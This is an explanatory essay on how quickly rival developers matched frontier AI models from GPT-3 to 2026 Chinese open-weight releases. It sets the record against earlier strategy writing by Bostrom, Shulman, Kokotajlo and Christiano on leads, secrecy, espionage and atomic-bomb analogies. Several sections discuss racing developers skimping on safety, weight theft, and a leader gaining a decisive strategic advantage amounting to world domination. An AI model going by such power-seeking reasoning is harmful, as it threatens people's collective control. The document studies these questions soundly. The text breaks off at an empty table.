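# How fast AI rivals caught up after 2020, and what earlier strategy writing had expected

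## What an AI lead consists of and how it can be lost

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. In May 2020 that meant GPT-3, a text-predicting model from the San Francisco company OpenAI. Six years later, companies in the United States and China were building models far beyond it, and some followers were close behind the leaders. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that a publicly downloadable model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on tests by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis.

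Before this sort of situation existed, writers on AI strategy debated whether a project that got ahead could keep its methods secret and stay ahead, and if not, what would shrink its lead. Their answers can now be checked against what has happened since.

A lead here is the time between one developer reaching a level of capability and a second developer reaching the same level. If the first reaches it in January and the second in September, the first had an eight-month lead and the second an eight-month lag. A fast follower is a developer that reaches a capability soon after someone else has shown it to be possible. Lead erosion is the shrinking of a lead by any means, whether the follower steals from the leader or buys more chips.

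### What goes into a model and what comes out

*The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper by Ben Buchanan published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, summarizes the technology in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computing power, algorithms and data are therefore three inputs to AI, and people who know how to combine them are a fourth. A rival has to acquire each in a different way.

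Compute is the amount of calculation, which in practice means chips, data centres and electricity. A follower can buy or rent compute but can't copy it, so matching the leader means finding the hardware. Data is easier to get, since a rival can collect much of the same text from the internet, buy it, or copy a collection that someone else has published. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' 2022 case studies, Ben Cottier estimated that the raw text behind GPT-3 would cost about $660,000 to produce. The compute for a whole project of that kind cost about 30 times as much, though this estimate is rough, with a range of 7 to 97 times.

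Algorithmic insight means knowledge of a method that gives more capability for the same compute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold gain every year without new chips. Such insight is hard to keep secret. Some insights run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences, and the same insight may sit in source code, in a slide deck and in the heads of forty employees. The most valuable insights are apparently as easy to leak as trivial ones. Participants in the RAND workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could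 have leaked through a chat at a party.

People can be persuaded to move, and they bring tacit knowledge with them, which is practical know-how that is hard to write down, such as what to do when a training run on thousands of chips goes wrong in its third week. Rethink Priorities estimated that the core team for a model like GPT-3 needed at least two years of combined experience with models of that scale. A small number of people could supply that, but people with this experience were scarce in 2022.

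All this work produces a file of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, which at two bytes each take up about 350 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it without repeating the work that produced them. RAND called them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer in a 2024 report. A thief can copy the weights, or a developer can give them away, which makes the model open-weight. Developers who keep their weights private usually sell access instead, letting customers send text to the company's servers and get text back. A rival can buy this access too, and although it doesn't get the weights, the answers it receives are useful training material.

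### The channels

A capability, or the means to build it, can pass from a leader to a follower through at least nine channels.

- Developers publish their methods, and rivals read the papers.
- A successful model shows rivals that an approach works, even if its developer explains nothing.
- Researchers change employers and take their know-how along.
- Some developers release weights on purpose.
- Weights leak when a person who has legitimate access to them passes them on without permission.
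- Spies, whether they work for a state or a company, steal weights, code or documents.
- Followers train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation.
- A second team has the same idea independently.
- Chips get cheaper and software tools get better, so that the same model costs less to build each year.

The last two are channels only in a loose sense, because nothing passes from leader to follower. They belong here because they limit what secrecy can achieve. Even if a laboratory had perfect security, others would eventually arrive at its ideas, and acting on those ideas would become cheaper.

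A developer can reveal an insight just by demonstrating a product that uses it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grade insights by how much an outsider can infer from the finished product. A subtle training trick may leave no trace that a user could notice, but the idea of a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers, is visible to everyone the day the product launches. Security measures can't hide that idea after launch, so the developer can protect it only by not launching.

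Openness doesn't eliminate a lead, however. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) observed that copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, so its originator has an effective monopoly for a while even after sharing it openly. He also noted that doing original research, even in a field where firms could simply read others' work, keeps them skilled enough to absorb what others find. A follower with no research staff gets much less out of a published paper than one with a good team.

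The channels also reinforce each other. Rethink Priorities uses the term "diffusion cascade" for cases in which smaller releases (a dataset, a minor model, software for splitting work across chips) add up until outsiders can build the large model that nobody released. Its case studies leave out leaks and espionage because neither seemed to have mattered by 2022. That may well have been right, but successful spies try to leave no trace, so the absence of known cases is weaker evidence against espionage than it would be against the use of published papers, which can be traced through citations.

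### Using, matching and surpassing

When a capability spreads, it matters a good deal whether the follower can now use a model, build one like it, or build the next one.

Running a large language model is cheap once its weights are available. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that BLOOM, an open-weight model about the size of GPT-3, could generate 150 million English words in a day for about $240 in computing. Running it required one excellent computer science graduate with three months to prepare. Buying the same number of words from GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service cost around $4,000 and required almost no skill. Hundreds or thousands of people could have run such a model on their own. Far fewer were known to have built one, and all of these builders were either companies that did business in machine learning and had more than $10 million in capital, or partnerships that included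 such a company.

Matching means training a comparable model oneself. The strict form is replication, in which a developer starts from scratch with the same design and gets within 2 per cent of the original's scores on the same tests. More often, developers do incremental research, changing known methods slightly and ending up with something as good or better without trying to copy anything. Both take chips and engineers, and so does using a stolen insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an insight can't be deployed at once, as stolen weights can, but it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Anyone who had obtained this technique before publication would have gained an advantage in each later generation of models, provided they could train models.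 Someone with no data centre could do little with a training recipe except sell it.

Surpassing is different again, and falling costs do much less for it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of why. A developer invests *i* dollars. The state of chip technology turns dollars into a number of calculations, *f_h(i)*, and the state of algorithms turns calculations into performance:

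*p = f_a(f_h(i))*

As both functions improve over time, any given level of performance gets cheaper to reach, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. In one of their examples, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But any given budget also buys more performance, including the biggest spender's, so by the time the follower can afford last year's frontier, the leader has used the same improvements to move on.

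A rough estimate of the lag combines the threefold yearly gain from algorithms with chips whose performance per dollar doubles every two years, the rate that Pilz and colleagues report. Together, these multiply what a dollar buys by about 4.2 each year. A follower that spends a tenth as much as the leader would then reach the leader's present level in about nineteen months without any theft or leaks, provided that both budgets stay fixed and the follower learns of every improvement immediately. Neither condition is realistic. The lag would be shorter if the follower's budget grew, and longer if the leader kept some improvements secret.

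The leader's advantage disappears in this model if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, and being first at that task is no longer worth much. The model does not apply when a developer releases its weights, because the follower can then skip the investment.

### Why a lead seemed to matter

The first people to write about AI leads were mostly thinking of machines much more capable than any human, and of the last months before someone built one, when time would be short. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, noted that several authors already wanted regulation to slow the field down and allow more time to make such machines safe. A lead was another way to get that time. Bostrom imagined a developer whose system is finished except for the means of controlling it,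 which will take another six months. The developer can pause to do that work if no rival is close, but in a close race pausing would give the lead to someone less careful. Likewise, only a developer with a large enough lead can accept safety measures that make its system slower or weaker. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2016) presents a formal model in which each team has reason to skimp on precautions to finish first.

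A lead could also confer power. Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. Lead erosion looks rather better given that danger, and Bostrom counted a lower chance of a small group capturing the future among the effects of a tighter race. Whether a shrinking lead is bad news therefore depends on how much one fears a rushed developer compared with an unrivalled one.

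How long could a leader actually stop? The obvious answer is as long as its lead, and the obvious answer may be too low. The economist Li Gan separates three quantities that are easy to run together. The capability gap is the distance between the two developers' models, the calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now, and the catch-up time is how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead. In the simplest version of the model in Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower moves at a speed *a* from its own research, plus a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month from what it learns from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower draws level after

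*T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)* months.

Suppose a follower starts 100 points behind the leader. Each month it closes 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap by learning from the leader, and another 3.4 points through its own research. At first it gains almost 17 points a month, a pace that would close the gap in six months. Its monthly gain falls to about 10 points at the halfway mark and to fewer than 5 when ten points remain, because there is little left to learn from the leader. As a result, closing the whole gap takes twelve months.

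Gan took the twelve-month figure as an input, along with a lead of four to eight months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards to the share of the follower's progress that must come from the leader. That share is 80 per cent for a six-month lead, and ranges from 58 to 94 per cent for leads of four to eight months. If followers do most of their own research, catch-up time shrinks towards the length of the lead itself. The model also assumes that the follower learns from the leader at a slow, steady rate. This is reasonable for published papers and staff who change employers, but not for theft of the leader's model weights, which would let the follower use a model as good as the leader's the same day.

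### Timeline, 2020 to 2026

Rethink Priorities gives dates for the models up to 2022. The July 2026 launches appear in the Xinhua report, The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) and Liu's *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (2026).

| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI |
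| December 2020 (published December 2021) | Gopher | DeepMind |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta |
| August 2022 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI |
| 2023 | LLaMA, and the leak of its weights | Meta |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek |
| 17 July 2026 (weights 27 July) | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI |
| July 2026 | Qwen3.8 (preview) | Alibaba |
| 31 July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Flash (public beta) | DeepSeek |

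## What strategy writers expected before 2022

Before GPT-3, people writing about AI leads had no record of companies copying one another's language models, so they argued from economics and the history of weapons. Some thought a leader could keep its ideas to itself for years. Others thought it would have to sell them, or would never own enough of them to matter.

### One big idea or many small ones

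In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single project could quickly get far ahead of the rest of the world by building an AI that improved itself. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group guide to one chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reports that Hanson framed the dispute as one about "architectural" innovations, meaning design ideas with very large effects. He doubted that AI had many. In nine years as an AI researcher he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices. In his experience, big systems depended on getting many details right, and researchers mostly rediscovered variations on what others had already found.

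When progress in a field depends on a few big ideas, a project that has one of them is far ahead, but it loses nearly all of its lead once the idea gets out. Hanson thought AI progress depended on many details instead. In a field like that, a single leak gives little away, but no project is likely to own most of the details, and a rival who lacks one will usually find a substitute.

Some writers had argued that AI regulation would fail because countries compete, citing failed efforts to stop nuclear proliferation. Shulman's 2009 paper discussed how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons. In a later piece, Shulman and Armstrong imagined a government that starts an AI Manhattan Project to get a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, then uses the AI for research. A rival a few months behind might be many generations of technology behind until its own AI did the same work.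 They thought a lead of many generations was much more likely than a lead of one to let the leader disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

As evidence that a government could get months or years ahead, Shulman and Armstrong pointed to the first nuclear tests of the first five nuclear powers, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union and Britain, the second and third on that list, tested four and seven years after the United States, even though the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and Britain had formally taken part in it.

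Bostrom's chapter, in KatjaGrace's summary, gives historical cases in which the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. For AI, the size of the gap could depend on how readily ideas spread and whether governments regulate the winner or confiscate its winnings. Staying ahead may also get easier once a project is far enough in front, and a project staffed by AI may have less trouble with disloyal employees. Above all, faster progress in the final stretch widens the gap. If progress is accelerating, a second project can begin its own rapid ascent before the first has finished and still be far behind when the first finishes. Bostrom also noted that shared knowledge might favour small teams, because if most of the necessary insights were openly available, a small team could assemble them and add what was missing.

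The same guide includes a dissent by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who thought Bostrom had not explained why AI should differ from other technologies, which usually spread throughout the world. A small group with an advantage still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and it normally sells or leases its technology because a technology is worth more when more people use it. War is an exception because selling would strengthen the enemy, but even then Christiano expected coalitions to form and share technology until only a handful of factions remained.

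Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make it equivalent to a $10 trillion effort, still a modest part of world output, while a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He called a jump on this scale conceivable but unlikely. The calculation assumes the team must beat everybody at once, an assumption later writers attacked.

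KatjaGrace doubted that the choice between selling and hoarding would be strategic, because she expected one option to be obviously better once the situation arose. For instance, the inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it to seize power alone, although writing might well have looked like a good candidate for that.

### What openness does to a race

Bostrom's later paper on openness starts from how companies were doing AI research at the time. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, sometimes with the code. Staff and interns also carried ideas from one employer to another. Bostrom thought that self-interest as well as idealism drove this openness. Researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation with future employers, and the most talented young researchers have the most to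 gain. A laboratory that stops publishing therefore becomes less attractive to the people it most wants to hire, even if its secrets are kept.

If every developer has the same algorithms, or even the same source code, the main advantages one could still have over another are computation and data. Bostrom expected that in such a world more developers would be close to the frontier and the final race would be tighter. He was much less sure that openness would speed up the field as a whole, and he expected any such effect to be modest.

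Those extra competitors could be giants or small teams. Which of them openness helps depends on whether hardware or ideas are the bottleneck, and Bostrom said this was unclear. Sharing algorithms moves influence towards those who are already rich and powerful, because they can buy compute, whereas a breakthrough in algorithms may come from anywhere. But openness also reduces the advantage of size. When everyone works in secret, each group must make every discovery for itself, and a group twice as large has more than twice the chance of finishing first. Its chance falls to roughly twice if all the groups draw on shared knowledge and the winner adds only the last insight.

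### The case for hoarding

By 2019, strategy writers commonly said that no AI project would get far ahead. They expected AI to grow as industry had, with many projects taking part and ideas spreading between them through trade and theft. The leader would always have rivals just behind it, and coalitions would form to offset its advantage. People who held this view often cited Christiano, who expected the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. This kind of gradual, widely shared acceleration is called "soft takeoff". In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's comparison but denied that the other predictions followed from it. He put the chance that a single project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

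Kokotajlo first asks how long a lead would have been decisive in the past. He rates countries at war the way chess players are rated, where a player 400 points above another wins about 90 per cent of the time. Several times in the last 300 years, he claims, the strongest country would have had a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. Ironclad steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He says that he is no historian, and this part of the argument is a series of examples, though the naval ones are hard to dismiss.

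He then divides the 30 years by the speed of progress. If the future runs ten times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, three years hold as much change as 30 did then. At a hundred times the speed, the same change takes less than four months. A fixed lead therefore gains value as progress accelerates, because a follower that stays one year behind falls further behind in technology.

Christiano had found it hard to see how a project could get a year ahead without out-innovating the whole world. Kokotajlo answers with a toy model in which each project makes innovations at some rate, decides whether to publish them, and can use its own private innovations plus everything that is public. Suppose the leader makes ten a year and the runner-up makes nine, both keeping them all private, while everybody else together makes a hundred and publishes them. After five years the leader has 550 innovations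 to work with and the runner-up has 545. The rest of the world did most of the inventing, but both projects can use that work, so the gap between them depends only on their private innovations and grows by one every year. If having more innovations also helps a project produce new ones faster, the gap grows faster still.

This version of the model has no leaks in it, and a small addition shows how much hangs on them. Let *a* be the number of innovations a project makes in a year, and *L* the average number of years before one of its secrets gets out. Its private stock then stops growing at

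*H = a × L*

If secrets last one year on average, the leader's stock of secret innovations levels off at ten and the runner-up's at nine, so the gap stays at one innovation. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster and secrets still last a year, the stocks level off at 100 and 90, and the gap grows to ten. But if secrets also last only a tenth as long, the stocks level off at ten and nine again, and the faster research doesn't increase the leader's advantage.

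The argument depends heavily on Kokotajlo's claim that leaks and successful spying will not speed up along with research. He reasons that the people involved will still be human, working in companies and governments much like today's and using more or less the same internet. He is not very confident of this, since new technology could make spying easier or harder. He cites the Soviet Union, which had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb.

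Kokotajlo also had to explain why a leader would not sell. He said that AI companies could go for years without profits, and that DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He saw no reason for this to change much, so a leader might operate for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government.

In Kokotajlo's story, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the acceleration, and some attract huge investments or become state property. The front-runner is a year ahead, which he thinks is normal for technology projects, though leaks, spying and sales perhaps cut that to six months. By then, he says, six months are worth 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. Half a year at 10 to 100 times the old speed is only 5 to 50 years, so his figure requires progress to have sped up by another factor of three. That is possible if the acceleration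 continues, but the difference matters because at the original speeds most of the range falls short of the 30 years he started from.

England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, because spies and entrepreneurs got blueprints and skills past the customs officers. Kokotajlo raises this objection himself and replies that whole economies are much leakier than AI projects. He is surely right about that, but England's failure still shows that a government may want to hoard technology and be unable to.

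### What his critics said

Kokotajlo soon added a note saying that feedback, especially Christiano's, had led him to plan a much better version. The most damaging objection was that companies let others use their inventions for money, which funds more research, so a project that refuses to sell has less to spend on compute and falls behind those that sell. On this view, DeepMind could afford not to sell because it didn't yet have much of value to sell.

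Kokotajlo answered that all this was true in the long run, but that investors could fund a project for several years. His critics replied that several years is the long run if the economy is growing that fast, and that anyone rich enough to fund the leading project one year would be relatively poor a few years later. He largely conceded this, granting that a hoarding company's lead would shrink along with its relative funding. But he argued that governments could tax the booming economy and use the revenue to fund a secret project. His argument therefore still holds for a state but is much weaker for a company.

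Another commenter suggested that a leading AI company could keep its methods secret and still sell services, as Google sells the use of its search engine without revealing its algorithms. The company might add controls to stop customers from using the services for AI research. Kokotajlo liked the idea. It would give the company an income, provided that customers could not work out its methods from the product.

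Writers also disagreed about what drives AI progress. Kokotajlo thought it came largely from rare, smart people talking face to face, so he expected coalitions against the leader to be hard to organize. His critics gave more weight to compute, energy and data. If those inputs determine progress, a project with more of them than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and would be better described as a coalition of states. Kokotajlo replied that a leader needs only more than any single rival, which is much easier to achieve. One reader returned to the battleship example to argue against him. When a better type of ship appeared, every country with enough shipyards switched to it and the arms race restarted, so a design advantage did not last long and a lasting gap was more likely to come from the capacity to build.

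An objection about stolen code supported Kokotajlo's argument. In the industrial era, a rival had 30 years to understand what it had taken. In a much faster world, a team that steals source code may have only a few months before the code is out of date, and it lacks the intuition of the engineers who wrote it. A participant in KatjaGrace's reading group had already asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Some years later, another participant replied that the code might be specific to the leader's computers, and that the rival might take a while to admit that its own approach was losing.

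### What the Soviet spies got

Nearly everyone in this debate used the atomic bomb as an example, but they drew different conclusions from the Soviet Union's four-year delay in building one. Kokotajlo took the delay as evidence that a lead can survive spying, while Shulman and Armstrong treated it as a gap that spying had already shortened. Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) gives a fuller picture with dates for three weapons, adapted from Bostrom's book.

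| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 |

The Soviet lag fell from four years to one, or to three if one counts the first true Soviet fusion bomb in 1955 instead of the 1953 test, which got most of its power from fission. Britain bought its 1968 missiles from the United States. China started behind France and overtook it twice.

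Estimates differ on how much time, if any, espionage saved the Soviet atomic programme. By 1944 its head was working through some 3,000 pages of stolen documents, and the total may eventually have reached 10,000. Ord reports that estimates of the time saved usually run from one to two years, while the historian David Holloway put it at two to three. Another historian, Michael Gordin, thought it an open question whether the Soviets saved any time, since they checked everything so laboriously, though the documents certainly reduced their uncertainty. If espionage saved one to three years, the American lead would have been five to seven years without it, and the spies reduced that lead by 20 to 43 per cent.

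In 2021 an essayist examined Soviet atomic espionage for lessons about AI. The most valuable information the spies delivered was the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, which the Soviets copied for their first test. It came from two separate spies, which mattered because the programme's leaders feared execution if the test failed, and agreement between the two made an American deception less likely. The design also helped the Soviets get around a shortage of high-grade uranium ore. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's supply, which made a uranium bomb slow and expensive for anyone else, but the Soviets' poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium. The restriction on materials failed because the design had not been kept secret. The essayist suggested that restrictions on AI chips could fail in the same way.

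The essayist thinks that whether stolen ideas would be worth as much in AI depends on the scaling hypothesis, the claim that existing methods will produce extremely capable AI if developers make the models large enough. If the hypothesis holds, a follower lacks hardware and the will to pay for it, and a stolen algorithm does little about either. If progress instead comes in jumps, each from an abstract insight that a person could explain quickly, a spy can give a rival an entire jump by passing on the insight. The implosion bomb was an insight of this kind, but AI might have no equivalent.

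Engineering falls in between. Ten thousand pages can hold a lot of concrete detail, such as plant designs and methods for separating isotopes. But even firm believers in scaling warned that copying a scaled-up system takes more adjustment and unwritten craft than expected. Espionage might therefore matter in a world of scaling too, but by moving a lot of dull information. Tacit knowledge is harder to move. The essayist's main example is research taste, the sense of which problems are worth attacking, which students acquire slowly from people who already have it. A spy could try to write this knowledge down, or could go and work for the follower. The Soviets brought some of their agents home but did not trust them enough to make much use of them.

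The essayist expected AI spies to have different motives from the atomic spies, who mostly acted out of sympathy for communism. Money would probably be a stronger motive, because companies have nothing like the government's system of security clearances and the penalties for stealing from them are lower. Nationalism or the belief that software should be free could take the place of communism. A few spies might be enough, since fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project workers spied for the Soviets.

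However, the analogy fails in one respect, because a trained model can be copied and sent electronically, unlike a finished bomb. Under the scaling hypothesis, a stolen idea is worth less, but stolen weights should be worth more, since the thief doesn't have to pay for training.

Spies were also only part of how the bomb spread. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret, and only one other person is known to have thought of it in the next five years. Then a German chemist published the discovery of fission, and three more physicists, working separately, saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. Szilard's secret had lasted because fission had not yet been discovered, and once that discovery was public, he could not have stopped others from reaching the same idea by keeping quiet.

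Secrecy itself gave away some information. In 1940 the Soviets guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known physicists had stopped publishing in journals. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, then deleted a sentence from the second printing about reactor poisoning, a build-up of by-products that can stall a reactor. The Soviets compared the two versions line by line and learned that poisoning was a problem to worry about. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that a bomb was possible, which Ord ranks among the most important secrets. The Soviet government expanded its programme immediately afterwards because it now knew the money would not be wasted.

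Publication could be surprisingly ineffective compared with espionage. American researchers published an article on how they had made neptunium, which decays into plutonium, but the Soviets didn't notice it for three years, until their spies alerted them to plutonium. Even a country that had every document still needed factories. All the scientific work on the Manhattan Project accounted for 8 per cent of its cost, and a follower with perfect spies would still have had to pay most of the other 92 per cent.

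### Six expectations

Some of these arguments concern events that have not happened, but evidence since 2020 can bear on the others, which are about how fast ideas spread and what followers lack.

1. A leader that wants to keep its methods secret can do so for years, and its lead over the runner-up will hold or grow. Kokotajlo thought this a serious possibility, well short of a certainty. Christiano expected technology to diffuse, and Bostrom had given a reason why secrecy would cost a company some of its best recruits. The expectation fails if methods that leaders try to hide turn up at their rivals within months.

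2. Commercial pressure will make leaders sell, and what they sell will help their rivals catch up. Christiano and the other critics of 2019 held the part about pressure, and Kokotajlo resisted it, at least for a project with patient backers. He did list sales among the ways in which innovations get out, if the product is easy to copy. The commenter who brought up Google's search engine accepted the pressure and thought that the methods could stay hidden anyway.

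3. The closest follower will be a few months to a few years behind. This was Bostrom's range for past technologies, and Kokotajlo's year, narrowing to six months, falls inside it. Christiano gave no figure. Almost any plausible result would fit so wide a range, so a bare confirmation would be worth little. It is more useful to ask where in the range followers have been, and whether they have been getting closer.

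4. Where methods are open, compute and data will decide who keeps up. Bostrom said so directly, and the critics who stressed energy and shipyards thought much the same. Kokotajlo put more weight on a few exceptional people. Followers that regularly matched the leader with far less compute would count against Bostrom here, especially if they used the same published methods.

5. Espionage will shorten leads a great deal if progress depends on a few abstract insights, and much less if it depends on scale. The condition comes from the essay of 2021. Hanson's picture of many small details likewise implies that no single stolen idea would be worth much. Shulman and Armstrong attached no such condition when they used the Soviet case as a guide. Kokotajlo expected spying to succeed only slightly more often than it already did.

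6. Followers will be slow to use what they obtain, because much of the necessary knowledge is in people's heads and moves when the people do. The essayist stressed the difficulty of transferring such knowledge, and Bostrom the movement of staff. The participant who asked why a rival couldn't just run the leader's code was sceptical. That doubt seems reasonable for using a finished model and less so for building the next one.

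### A state project or a company with customers

Someone could accept this list and still object to checking it against the years since 2020, because these writers had other situations in mind. Shulman and Armstrong wrote about governments that had an AI capable of doing research. Kokotajlo's companies become secretive only once innovation is speeding up, and by then some of them belong to the state. Bostrom's tight race takes place just before superintelligence. A company that sells access to a language model behaves differently from any of these. To find customers, it advertises what its model can do, even if it tries to hide its methods, whereas the Manhattan Project hid both its methods and its existence. It also can't move its staff to a guarded town in the desert, as the American government did at Los Alamos.

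The objection is strongest against the first expectation. If companies' methods leaked within months, Kokotajlo could say that none of them had really become secretive. A company that kept an important method secret for two years, despite ordinary offices and steady staff turnover, would be stronger evidence, because it would suggest that a determined state could do at least as well. Even that inference is shaky, because a secret state project also attracts better spies. For example, spies took thousands of pages from the Manhattan Project despite its military security.

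The second expectation still applies in full, since it was always about selling. So does the third, because Bostrom based his estimates of the gaps on past technology projects and Kokotajlo thought a one-year lead was normal for those of his own day. The reasoning behind the fourth requires only that developers share their methods, so it applies to commercial AI to the extent that they do. The sixth is about how people learn from documents and from one another, which a government takeover would not obviously change.

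Espionage is harder to judge. The 2021 essay drew its history from a government project, but its author expected the most important AI spying to target private companies unless the leading research moved elsewhere. The objection therefore has less force against that essay than against Shulman and Armstrong. But the more a government believes that AI will decide its security, the more it will spend on stealing AI. A record with little successful spying might mean that spying contributes little, but it might equally mean that governments had not yet tried very hard or that nobody caught them.

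Kokotajlo's claim about the value of a lead is separate from the lead's measured length. A six-month lead could amount to half a year of ordinary progress or fifty years of the Industrial Revolution, depending on how fast research is moving at the time.

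## How GPT-3 was matched, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI had tried holding a model back before GPT-3. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text predictor with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but published only a smaller version. By May it was calling this a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions until the full one was out. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought this was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

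Outsiders needed about six months to replicate GPT-2. In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. None had released a full-size copy, and two teams had adopted staged releases of their own. That same month, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University put a copy online. In *OpenGPT-2*, they pointed out that OpenAI's release strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate, and offered their copy as evidence that it wasn't. Google had lent them the chips for free. Gokaslan later said that a high school student could replicate GPT-2 with enough money and the training code NVIDIA had since published.

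OpenAI released the full model in November. By then, OpenAI had results from a Cornell survey in which readers gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for text from an already public version half the size.

GPT-3 was a much bigger model to copy than GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* described it in May 2020 as a model with 175 billion parameters that could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Training it took roughly a hundred times as much compute as training GPT-2, and OpenAI never released the weights.

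### How Cottier studied the followers

The fullest account of how other developers matched GPT-3 is a set of case studies by Ben Cottier, published by Rethink Priorities in the winter of 2022–23. Cottier defines a GPT-3-class model as one that predicts text one piece at a time, uses all its parameters for every piece, and has enough training data for its size. Its training must also have taken at least 10^23 arithmetic operations, about a third of what GPT-3 needed. Cottier used compute as a stand-in for ability because a Korean model and an English one can't be compared on the same tests. The definition has no upper limit, so it includes models much better than GPT-3.

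Cottier studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3. Two did not meet the definition, but Cottier included them because the attempts were interesting. A less detailed survey, running to September 2022, found 13 models that met the definition.

Cottier distinguished four ways a model can spread: open publication, replication, incremental research, and multiple discovery, where two developers reach the same result independently. The evidence came from published papers and from interviews or emails with about 30 experts, 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

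### Seven months or twenty-three

DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, trained a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of the GPT-3 paper's publication. The model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and finished training in December 2020, but DeepMind said nothing publicly about it for a year. Gopher beat the best existing results on 100 tasks, 81 per cent of those in DeepMind's comparison.

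The usual figure for this lag is seven months, counted from when OpenAI published GPT-3 to when DeepMind finished training Gopher. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 by October 2019, which would mean DeepMind finished its model about 14 months later. That is the right measure of how long OpenAI held the lead, although it depends on the guess about October. The two papers came out 19 months apart, so an outsider relying on them would have overestimated the lead by five months.

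Cottier also warns against treating Gopher as typical, because DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 came out. That work began soon after Geoffrey Irving, the last author on the Gopher paper, joined from OpenAI in October 2019. Irving told Cottier, however, that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

The longer figure, 23 months, is how long it took for a developer openly trying to replicate GPT-3 to publish a result and share the weights. Meta did this in May 2022 with OPT-175B. Researchers with a relevant publication could apply for the weights, and Cottier guessed that about a thousand people would qualify.

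Meta spent very little of the 23 months building the model. By Cottier's estimates, its project took 78 days from its start to a trained model, and the paper appeared four months later. Meta had therefore not started for about the first 16 months. OpenAI's project had taken an estimated 92 days. The two lags differ so much partly because DeepMind was already working towards such a model and Meta wasn't, and partly because DeepMind had no interest in producing a replica or giving one away.

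OPT-175B may not have matched GPT-3. *OPT*, Meta's paper of May 2022, described the model as "comparable to GPT-3". On the 14 benchmarks available for both models, it was about 2 per cent less accurate on average, which only just met Cottier's threshold for replication. People who used both models complained that OPT was much worse in practice, and some thought it worse than a model with about a ninth as many parameters. In January 2023 Cottier accepted that OPT-175B was very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall, and said that with hindsight it probably should not have counted as a replication. If it is excluded, nobody had publicly replicated GPT-3 by the end of 2022.

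### The other models

Cottier's survey and case studies between them cover 14 followers.

| Made public | Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
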